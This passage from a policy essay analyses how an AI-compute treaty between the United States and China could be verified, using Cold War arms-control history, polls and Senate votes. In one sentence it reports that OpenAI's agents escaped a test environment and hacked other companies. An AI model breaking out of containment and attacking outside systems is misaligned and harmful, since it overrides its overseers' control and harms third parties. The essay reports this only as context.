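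The organisation would also struggle to hire inspectors. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company might be eager to hire an inspector who had just spent two years inside its competitors' data centres, and collateral information could leak that way too.

### The claim that AI cannot be verified

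Some critics think this effort is misplaced. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that meaningful verification is almost impossible against an adversary, and that AI makes it harder still. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or limited, and that developers' secrecy about their models rules out effective verification.

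Opponents of an agreement expect that China would sign it and then cheat, while American courts and companies would make the United States comply. As evidence that controls on AI can be evaded, they cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with lying about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips and chipmaking machines.

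Their point about inventory is a good argument against a treaty that tries to control how people use a model, but a much weaker one against a compute threshold, because inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. Verification researchers also dispute the claim that nobody can inspect computing time, which is what compute accounting tries to do. Privacy-preserving checks are meant to address the concern about secrecy by letting a developer prove how it used its chips without revealing its secrets.

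*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Baker's view that certain preparations would reduce the problems of verifying AI to a level that nuclear arms control has handled successfully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) describes six layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblowers, so that cheating missed by one layer might still be caught by another. Baker also says that the research still needs significant progress before states could be confident in the results.

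Dodge and Hochberg's policy needs some of the same tools. To keep chips away from China, the United States would have to know where the chips were and who was renting them, which is much of what a treaty inspectorate would need to know. The Singapore case therefore counts against their alternative too. But export controls can do some good even if some chips get through, while a single hidden cluster could defeat a treaty.

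Hidden clusters are the more serious problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, notes that its own estimate of the detectable size rests on a single study. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, but about three days to reach Scher and colleagues' lower limit of 10²⁴.

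Dodge and Hochberg are close to right about present technology, since Harack and colleagues also found that states could not yet verify such rules. The disagreement is mostly about the next few years. *How to Catch a GPU* does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and suggests that concerns about sovereignty may become an obstacle before technical limits do.

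### Distrust of the checking equipment

Even a perfect design would not help if one side distrusted the equipment. China has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, and American policy is to keep Chinese technology out of AI infrastructure. Beijing might fear that secure processors made by an American company were sending out secrets, while Washington might fear that Chinese-made ones would report a forbidden run as legal.

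Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters, simple optical parts with no software, would divide the light in each cable so that each side could read the traffic with its own machines. The two sides would generate any random numbers the system needed together, by a kind of remote coin toss, so that neither could fix the outcome. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from MIRI, has the same aim for the whole process, from the developer's servers to the final report.

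The facility that re-runs the samples is the hardest part to trust, because it would have to handle the developer's real code and data. The host must be sure nothing leaks, and the inspectors must be sure the host has not rigged the result. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

Nuclear arms control specialists have a partial solution for detecting hidden changes in simpler devices. They make more devices than they need, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and use the rest. This works much less well for an AI chip, because a hidden change could be tiny among its tens of billions of transistors.

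Daley suggests that the two countries start testing equipment together, perhaps unofficially, before they negotiate a treaty. Scientists from many countries jointly developed and tested much of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on the treaty. That work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

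## What publics, experts and AI developers say

Any government that agreed to AI inspections would have to defend them at home. Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that most Americans want stricter rules for AI or slower development. But pollsters have rarely asked whether people would accept foreign inspectors in their own country's data centres. Support for a treaty doesn't reliably show that they would, because people can like the idea of inspecting a rival without having thought about being inspected themselves.

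### Cold War polls

The best early evidence comes from 1950s national surveys in six countries, published in *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) and run mainly by George Gallup's polling institute and its foreign affiliates. The first question asked whether people would favour or oppose "a world-wide organization which would make sure, by regular inspection" that no country, including Russia and the United States, made nuclear bombs or missiles. The second asked about making it everyone's duty to report secret weapons work. The third asked whether respondents would themselves report such work to the organisation's office in their country.

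| Country | Favour the inspection organisation | Favour a duty to report | Would report it themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% |
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% |

Melman asked about reporting because building a few hundred missiles in secret would take thousands of workers, and a single defector could expose the project. Inspectors could therefore rely on the public to catch some of what they missed. Melman did not expect everyone who said they would report a secret project to do so, but thought even half of them would be a great help.

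Support for the inspection organisation was lowest in the United States and Britain, the only two of the six countries that had nuclear weapons. People may have been less supportive where there was more to inspect, but two countries are little evidence, and support was only slightly higher in India, which had none. The wording also made it easy to agree. The inspectors would come from a world organisation rather than Moscow, and nothing in the question suggested that they might enter American factories or learn military secrets there.

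Melman had no comparable figures for the Soviet Union and doubted that they would mean much. A poll is informative only if people feel free to give their own political opinions, and he thought Soviet citizens felt free to do so only to a rather limited degree.

Large majorities of Americans later supported the 1963 test ban and the 1987 INF Treaty. The test ban had no inspectors, so we can't tell from its popularity whether people would have accepted them. The INF Treaty did bring Soviet officers to American bases and factories, and evidently most people supported it anyway. But people could easily have supported it to get rid of Soviet missiles without liking, or even knowing about, the inspections.

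### Slowing down, with or without China

In September 2026, several polls asked Americans about the pace of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent at about the right pace and 8 per cent too slowly.

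Results vary more when the question mentions falling behind. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, described in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported that in April a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. But in a September Politico poll, summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. In the same poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

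These questions are about the United States slowing down or regulating alone. The polls may understate support for a joint slowdown, since Americans would have less reason to fear falling behind if China kept to the same limits. They could also overstate it, since many people might expect China to cheat.

Questions about international cooperation are rarer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited from online panels. Fifty-five per cent supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26 per cent opposed it. Of the 15 measures for which the institute broke down support by party, this one had the least support among both Democrats and Republicans. An agreement with China might be even less popular, although some voters may see more point in restraining a rival than in coordinating with allies.

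### The question pollsters have hardly asked

*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, comes closest of these surveys to covering inspection. The 1,202 adults surveyed received a briefing, with arguments for and against each proposal, before giving their opinion. Seventy-four per cent wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban, down from 81 per cent in 2024. Most supported this even though majorities also found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that limits could give an enemy an advantage.

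In the same survey, 78 per cent supported letting the government audit AI programs that already make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or health care, and order companies to fix any problems. If everyone answered both questions, at least 52 per cent supported both the international agency and the domestic audits (74 + 78 − 100). But the survey had no question about whether the international agency should carry out audits in the United States, and people who support an American official checking a hiring program for bias may not support a Chinese inspector examining a training run.

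A useful poll question would specify who the inspectors were, where they could go and what they could see. For instance, pollsters could ask whether people would favour a treaty limiting AI if Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres and American inspectors could visit Chinese ones. Until pollsters ask something like this, nobody can say with much confidence whether the American public would accept inspection.

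### Surveys in China

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices.

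Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They also preferred international to national regulation, but this effect was only about a quarter as large and came from five of the countries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so, as in 1958, the public was less enthusiastic in the countries with the most to inspect.

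Respondents could not tell from the phrase "international level" whether inspectors would come. Someone in Chengdu who preferred national regulation might have opposed foreign inspectors, opposed foreign rules, or simply trusted the Chinese government to do the job better.

The Chinese figures also need more caution than the American ones. The researchers matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender and education, but drew it from an online panel, which can miss people who are rarely online. As Melman suspected of Soviet polls, respondents may also have given the answer they thought was politically safe. Their answers did not simply repeat official policy, though, since Beijing calls the UN the main channel for governing AI. Even a perfect survey would be of limited use in predicting Chinese policy, because the leadership does not have to win elections.

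Fear of AI does not always make people want restraint. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries including China and the United States, found that those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of using it in the armed forces. The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible explanation is that some people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it.

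### How firm public support is

Support for an AI policy depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning new data centres from their area, 57 per cent chose the ban over a data centre with no rules for its AI, but 38 per cent chose it over one with safety and security rules. Voters preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the temporary ban by 66 per cent to 21. A poll that offered only a treaty or an uncontrolled race would therefore probably exaggerate support for the treaty.

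Experiments could measure this better, but researchers do not seem to have run the most relevant one. It would describe the same AI treaty to all respondents while varying how inspectors would check each side and who endorsed the agreement. Stricter inspection might raise support by making Chinese cheating harder, or lower it by bringing Chinese inspectors to the United States, and this experiment could show which effect was larger. Lundgren and Tallberg varied neither the inspections nor the endorsers.

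Endorsements from the AI industry might not help much. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. President Trump's endorsement would have limits too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC survey. But those people would not necessarily oppose a treaty, and his support could still matter a great deal to Republicans who would distrust the same agreement from a Democrat.

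### AI employees and their employers

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that senior executives were among the signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

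The letter asked Washington to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They could also support building the tools without agreeing to their use in their own laboratories. However, an effort whose tools could check only Chinese companies would hardly be international, so many signatories would presumably accept some checks on their own employers. The letter leaves open how intrusive these checks could be.

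The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to turn the letter into a programme. It found the request vague enough to cover many different policies and made 23 recommendations of its own. Under these, the United States would build a "fully verifiable data center", pay for research on verification and use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It would also tighten export controls to extend its lead, and have its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without anyone's consent. The programme would prepare the United States for mutual inspection without committing it to take part. China might find this hard to trust, because the programme would also try to hold back Chinese industry.

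The heads of AI laboratories have also become more open to slowing AI development. After the OpenAI breach, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for a slowdown, which Ortutay and Sanders describe as a way to give government regulation time to catch up.

The most specific position on inspection is in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei calls for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified outside organisations. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and the automation of AI research, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable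 risk. Amodei compares this to how aviation regulators certify aircraft.

Amodei would therefore accept inspection of Anthropic by testers working under an American regulator, but that does not commit Anthropic to admitting foreign inspectors. The September calls also leave this unclear, since a company can support an international slowdown while hoping that satellites and chip records will be enough to verify compliance.

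The companies have a reason to want each other inspected. Axios describes them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. Because no company can rely on its competitors' promises, one that wants a general slowdown has to want every company inspected, including itself. This is a good argument for inspection among American companies. It applies to Chinese companies too, but in their case a leaked secret could also harm national security, and no company can accept that risk on the government's behalf.

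### Joint statements and the case for signing nothing

Some Chinese and Western scientists have jointly gone further than their governments. They meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023 and have included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, participants called on governments to register large training runs within their borders. In Venice that September, they called for research on ways to verify developers' safety claims while protecting their secrets, and suggested that states might eventually use these methods to check each other's claims.

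This comes closer than the July letter to accepting inspection of one's own side, because the methods would apply equally to China and the West. But the scientists presented it as a future possibility and hoped to rely on technical methods rather than visiting inspectors. They also signed as individuals, and none of them could grant access to a data centre.

Some American sceptics favour talking to China. Shortly before one of Trump's meetings with Xi, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market Washington think tank R Street, welcomed a dialogue but advised the United States not to sign anything. It supported crisis channels and voluntary norms, but warned against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits or "verifiable metrics" that would look like achievements at a summit.

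R Street concludes from two treaties that when compliance is hard to verify, an agreement helps the side that cheats or leaves. After Japan left the naval treaty system of the 1920s and 1930s, the other powers found that they had planned their fleets around limits Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union secretly broke the 1972 ban on biological weapons while other countries kept to it. R Street thinks AI is a particularly bad case because there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage" to count.

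Japan's withdrawal is a weak example, because Japan announced it was leaving and other navies could see the ships it built. Better inspections would not have prevented the withdrawal, though a treaty can reduce the damage by requiring long notice before a state leaves. The biological weapons ban fits R Street's argument much better, but it had no inspectors, so its failure is at least as good a reason to demand inspection as to avoid treaties. R Street also looks for something to count in the AI model itself, whereas a compute threshold would require counting chips and operations. These are closer to tonnage, although chips are far easier to hide than battleships.

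R Street does not discuss inspectors at American sites. If the United States followed its advice, it would not have to admit inspectors, but it would also have no right to send them to China.

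## Does stronger verification help or hurt a treaty's chances?

R Street advises against signing an AI agreement partly because compliance would be hard to check. Negotiators could meet that objection by giving inspectors more access, but they would lose supporters who worry about what the inspectors would see. Stronger verification can therefore help or hurt a treaty, depending on whether more of its potential opponents are worried about cheating or about what inspectors would see.

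When the Senate debated New START in 2010, some critics doubted that the treaty's verification measures would detect Russian cheating, while others thought Russia would learn too much about American nuclear forces (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). More inspections would have eased the first concern but worsened the second. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six votes more than the required two-thirds.

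The same conflict can divide a single government. *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* (Ford, 2011) describes it as a tension between "verifiability" and "negotiability". Ford was a senior official in the State Department's verification bureau in 2003 and 2004, when the department was planning how to verify a nuclear deal with North Korea. The bureau wanted checks strong enough to find a hidden uranium programme. The diplomats responsible for East Asia feared that such demands would rule out any deal. Each side suspected the other of bad faith. The secretary of state, Colin Powell, let the diplomats and their allies write the plan, but North Korea balked anyway. Ford admits he is biased, but his account suggests that asking for less verification does not help much when the other side doesn't want the deal.

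### Who decides what is adequate

Instruments have known detection limits, and engineers can estimate what it would cost to evade them, but neither fact determines how much undetected cheating a country should risk. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) therefore treats adequate verification as a question politicians have to settle among themselves and with the other side.

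Gallagher argues that rival states usually collect and judge the evidence separately, which gives each of them openings to cheat or spy. Opponents of arms control then exploit this difficulty to block an agreement. In Gallagher's history, governments agreed on verification when the important players at home and abroad wanted a treaty and thought the drawbacks of workable checks were acceptable. The history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified.

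One weakness of this argument is that anyone can call an objection a pretext once a treaty has failed. Daley, who applies Gallagher's work to AI, accepts that some objections will expose real defects and expects others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". The two kinds will often be hard to tell apart at the time.

The official American standard for verification has changed with the politics. Woolf explains that in the 1970s the United States called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. Reagan's officials thought this too lax, because the Soviet Union might also commit violations that had no military value but made the United States look weak. They wanted "effective" verification, which would detect those violations too.

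The Krasnoyarsk radar was such a violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019) judge in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that it could not have contributed much to defending Soviet territory against missiles. Washington still had good reason to pursue the violation, because it cast doubt on Soviet compliance elsewhere. The accusation also helped the administration justify its own missile defence plans.

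However, the two standards became hard to distinguish when Reagan's officials had to win support for a treaty. Paul Nitze told senators in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force unnoticed, which was close to the 1970s test. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, according to Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

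Under the U.S. Code, the leaders of the congressional foreign affairs committees can require the secretary of state to report how verifiable an arms control proposal is. In the report, the secretary must assume that the other side will use every method of concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit. An AI treaty would face the same test, and its critics could list many ways to conceal violations.

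### What the Senate votes show

| Treaty and year of vote | Checks | Vote | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988 | Resident inspectors and short-notice visits | 93–5 | Republican president, larger Soviet cuts, a summit deadline |
| 1974 and 1976 testing treaties, 1990 | On-site measurement of large explosions | 98–0 each | The Cold War was ending, and both sides already said they observed the limits |
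| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Worldwide monitoring stations and on-site inspections | 48–51 | Doubts about ageing American warheads, party conflict, a rushed debate |
| Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads, 2003 | None | 95–0 | Both sides planned the cuts anyway |
| New START, 2010 | Up to 18 inspections a year | 71–26 | Disputes over missile defence |

The votes clearly don't follow the strength of the checks. But presidents choose which treaties to put to a vote, so the table leaves out any that failed earlier because of weak verification. SALT II may be one. *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Dewey 1987), says doubts about verification played a crucial part in the treaty's failure. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 also contributed greatly.

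Verification mattered to the INF Treaty's approval. In spring 1988 senators delayed the debate after learning that Soviet officials were interpreting some of the inspection rules differently. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* reported that the Senate's five-month review had exposed flaws the administration had not noticed, and that Secretary of State George Shultz had to return to Geneva. Once he settled the disputed procedures, few senators wanted more verification. Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* records that the Senate voted 81 to 13 to set aside an amendment by the Republican Jesse Helms that would have delayed the treaty until the president certified the Soviet missile figures.

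The treaty had other advantages, though. The Soviet Union had to give up missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, compared with 856 for the United States. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist protected Republicans who voted for it. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), there were fears that election politics would delay the vote until 1989, but the Moscow summit forced the Senate to finish.

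The inspections were also less complete than the vote might suggest. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. Washington learned only then that the Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to three allies. Inspectors had no right to look for the missiles in those countries because they had not joined the treaty.

The order of events for the 1974 and 1976 testing treaties fits the view that stronger verification wins votes. The Reagan administration considered the 1974 treaty's verification too weak and would not seek ratification without improvements. This position was somewhat circular because, as SIPRI noted in 1985, important verification provisions could not take effect until the treaties were ratified. On 1 June 1990 the US and Soviet presidents signed new protocols with on-site measurement. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously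 that September, on the 25th according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 562*.

Hafemeister's account complicates the case. In 1987, six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, and Reagan broke the tie by accusing it of a "likely" violation. The accusation relied on a poor correction for geological differences between the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites. Two geophysicists had already proposed a better one, but the government dropped the charge only in 1990, after Americans had measured a Soviet explosion on site. Hafemeister, who was then the State Department's technical lead on testing, believes politics distorted the judgment. The new inspections may have helped mainly by giving officials a respectable reason to change their minds.

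The Senate Intelligence Committee also wrote a classified report of over 100 pages on the protocols, covering ways to evade the limits and the counterintelligence problems of admitting Soviet teams. What the teams might learn was fairly easy to contain because they would visit a test site to measure large explosions.

### Why the test ban failed in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had far more verification than the partial ban of 1963, but the US Senate rejected it, with the vote falling 19 short of the required two thirds. Only four Republicans supported it, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

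Party conflict shaped how the Senate handled the treaty. Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until President Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, one of them on global warming. When Democrats pressed for action, the Republican leaders suddenly offered a vote within days. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, which favours the treaty, reports that by Senator Jon Kyl's count, 34 senators had decided to vote no by 14 September, enough to defeat the treaty and three weeks before the October hearings. More than half the Senate then backed an attempt to postpone the vote, but it failed.

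Kyl denied that the defeat was merely political. The opponents' main argument was that without tests the country would gradually lose confidence in its own warheads, as James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, testified. That concern had little to do with inspectors. On cheating, the treaty's supporters replied that any tests too small to detect would not be militarily significant, which was essentially the 1970s standard.

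The two objections reinforced each other. New Paradigms Forum's *Thinking about CTBT* explains the fear that a rival could keep its weapons reliable through secret tests while American ones decayed. More inspections might have eased that fear, but they could not have shown that old warheads would still work, so stronger verification alone would probably not have saved the treaty.

Support from an influential senator of the other party might have done more to help the CTBT. Bunn recalls in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* that the 1963 partial test ban lacked two-thirds support until two days before the vote, when the Republican leader Everett Dirksen endorsed it. In 1999, Clinton had no Republican of similar influence backing the CTBT.

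Some hawks also value inspections for what they reveal. In 2009 Kyl warned that the United States would lose an important source of information about Russian forces when START expired, but he still voted against New START the next year. An AI treaty might similarly attract some sceptics of China by offering a look inside Chinese data centres, though Beijing would worry about exactly that access.

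### Bargaining in Beijing, and ways around the Senate

Outsiders know very little about the equivalent bargaining in China. In a discussion of the 1999 vote published by the Arms Control Association, one speaker said, citing private conversations, that China's nuclear weapons establishment would very much like to continue testing. But China had signed the test ban in September 1996, two months after finishing its last series of tests. Perhaps the leadership let the weapons designers finish their work before overruling them.

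China has still not ratified the treaty, which was not in force on its thirtieth anniversary, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). Opposition from the laboratories could explain China's failure to ratify, but so could a decision to wait for Washington. Without records of the internal debate, any figure for China's willingness to accept AI inspections is a guess about what a few leaders would accept rather than a count of votes.

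An American president could avoid the two-thirds requirement but would probably still need Congress's approval. Under American law, the president may not limit the country's armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with new legislation. Nixon got the 1972 freeze on long-range missiles approved through legislation, which needed only a simple majority in each house. The test ban treaty that the Senate rejected in 1999 would have failed under a simple-majority rule too. It is unclear whether a limit on commercial AI training would count as a limit on armaments. Even if it didn't, Congress would probably have to pass a law on access to private data centres.

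A non-binding political commitment can be easier to approve in Washington because it would need neither vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and the next American president abandoned it. China might therefore hesitate to reveal its secrets in return for such a commitment.

### A trade-off in numbers

A treaty reduces danger only if the United States and China both accept it and it then works. A rough measure of its expected benefit is the chance that the United States accepts, multiplied by the chance that China accepts and by the share of the danger the treaty would remove once in force. All the figures here are invented.

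| Checks | American acceptance | Chinese acceptance | Danger removed if in force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.11 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

As verification gets stronger, American acceptance rises at first, as senators who fear cheating become more willing to support the treaty, and then falls as agencies and companies start to worry about their own secrets. Chinese acceptance falls throughout. A treaty with heavy checks would be the best one if adopted, but proposing it would lead to the worst result because China would probably refuse.

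Heavy checks would become the best choice if better equipment revealed less and Chinese acceptance of them rose from 0.2 to above 0.54. Light checks would be as good as moderate ones if American acceptance doubled to 0.8, perhaps because a trusted Republican president vouched for the treaty, or if satellites and other intelligence improved enough to double the danger removed under light checks.

The figure of 0.3 for light checks may be an average that includes some chance of the treaty doing harm, which is what R Street fears. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that both sides comply, which removes 0.6 of the danger, and a 30 per cent chance that one side cheats unnoticed, which adds 0.4. The average is then 0.3. If the chance of cheating were 60 per cent, the average would be zero, and above that the treaty would be worse than no treaty.

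Multiplying the two governments' probabilities of acceptance also ignores the correlation between them. An AI disaster or a thaw in relations could make both governments more willing at once. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and each government accepts moderate checks with a probability of 0.9 in good times and 0.3 in bad times. Each still averages 0.6, but the chance that both accept is 0.45 rather than 0.36, which raises the result from 0.22 to 0.27.

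Terms that make one side more likely to accept a treaty can make the other less likely. *International Security on the Road to Nuclear Zero* (Gallagher, 2011) warns that negotiators will end up with too little support both at home and abroad if they win support in one place with moves that predictably increase opposition in the other. New START mentioned missile defence in its preamble to satisfy Russia but did not limit it, which Gallagher says intensified opposition in both countries. If the conditions that raised one side's chance of accepting to 0.9 always cut the other's to 0.3, the chance that both accept would be 0.27 and the result only 0.16.

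### Signing without checks, waiting, or starting small

The Moscow Treaty shows how easily an agreement without verification can pass. Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had any interest in evading it, because it only recorded cuts that both had already announced. Woolf notes that it did not even define the warheads it limited, so neither side could confirm the other's count. Such a treaty can be useful as a signal, but it removes little danger. If each side accepted one with a probability of 0.95 and it removed a tenth of the danger, the expected reduction would be about 0.09 of the danger. A limit on AI training would require both countries to give up something they want, so they would have a much stronger incentive to cheat.

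Suppose better equipment raised both probabilities of acceptance to 0.7 and removed 0.8 of the danger. The expected reduction in danger would be 0.39, compared with 0.22 for a treaty available now. But a treaty can't prevent harm that occurs before it exists, so waiting would be the better choice only if less than about 45 per cent of the danger fell in the years before the equipment was ready. Harack and colleagues estimate that the equipment would take about five years of serious effort, which is a long time in AI.

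Starting with modest checks and adding more avoids some of this delay. The missile treaties did this, moving from satellites in 1972 to counting warheads on site in 1991, but progress was slow and each addition needed fresh consent. To move faster, the parties could agree in advance which checks to add once the equipment had passed joint tests. Daley suggests also testing alleged evasion methods, under assumptions agreed beforehand and with independent replication. Opponents would then have to show that a loophole was real before demanding more access.

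A government may accept stronger verification more readily if it can leave the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year cap on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken so far.

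Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification when comparing possible conditions for relaxing the cap. Finke reasons that governments may change their minds about AI quickly, and that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. The ranking is not directly about inspections, but a right to leave the treaty could make them easier to accept too. If that right raised each side's chance of accepting moderate checks from 0.6 to 0.7, the treaty would still be the better option if it removed at least 0.44 of the danger, instead of 0.6.

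Senators have shown some interest in this kind of reassurance. After the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, General John Shalikashvili consulted members of both parties on Clinton's behalf. *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Shalikashvili, 2001) proposed that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years. An AI treaty would have to be reviewed much sooner. A right to withdraw would protect a country's freedom to train models, but not the secrets that inspectors had already seen.
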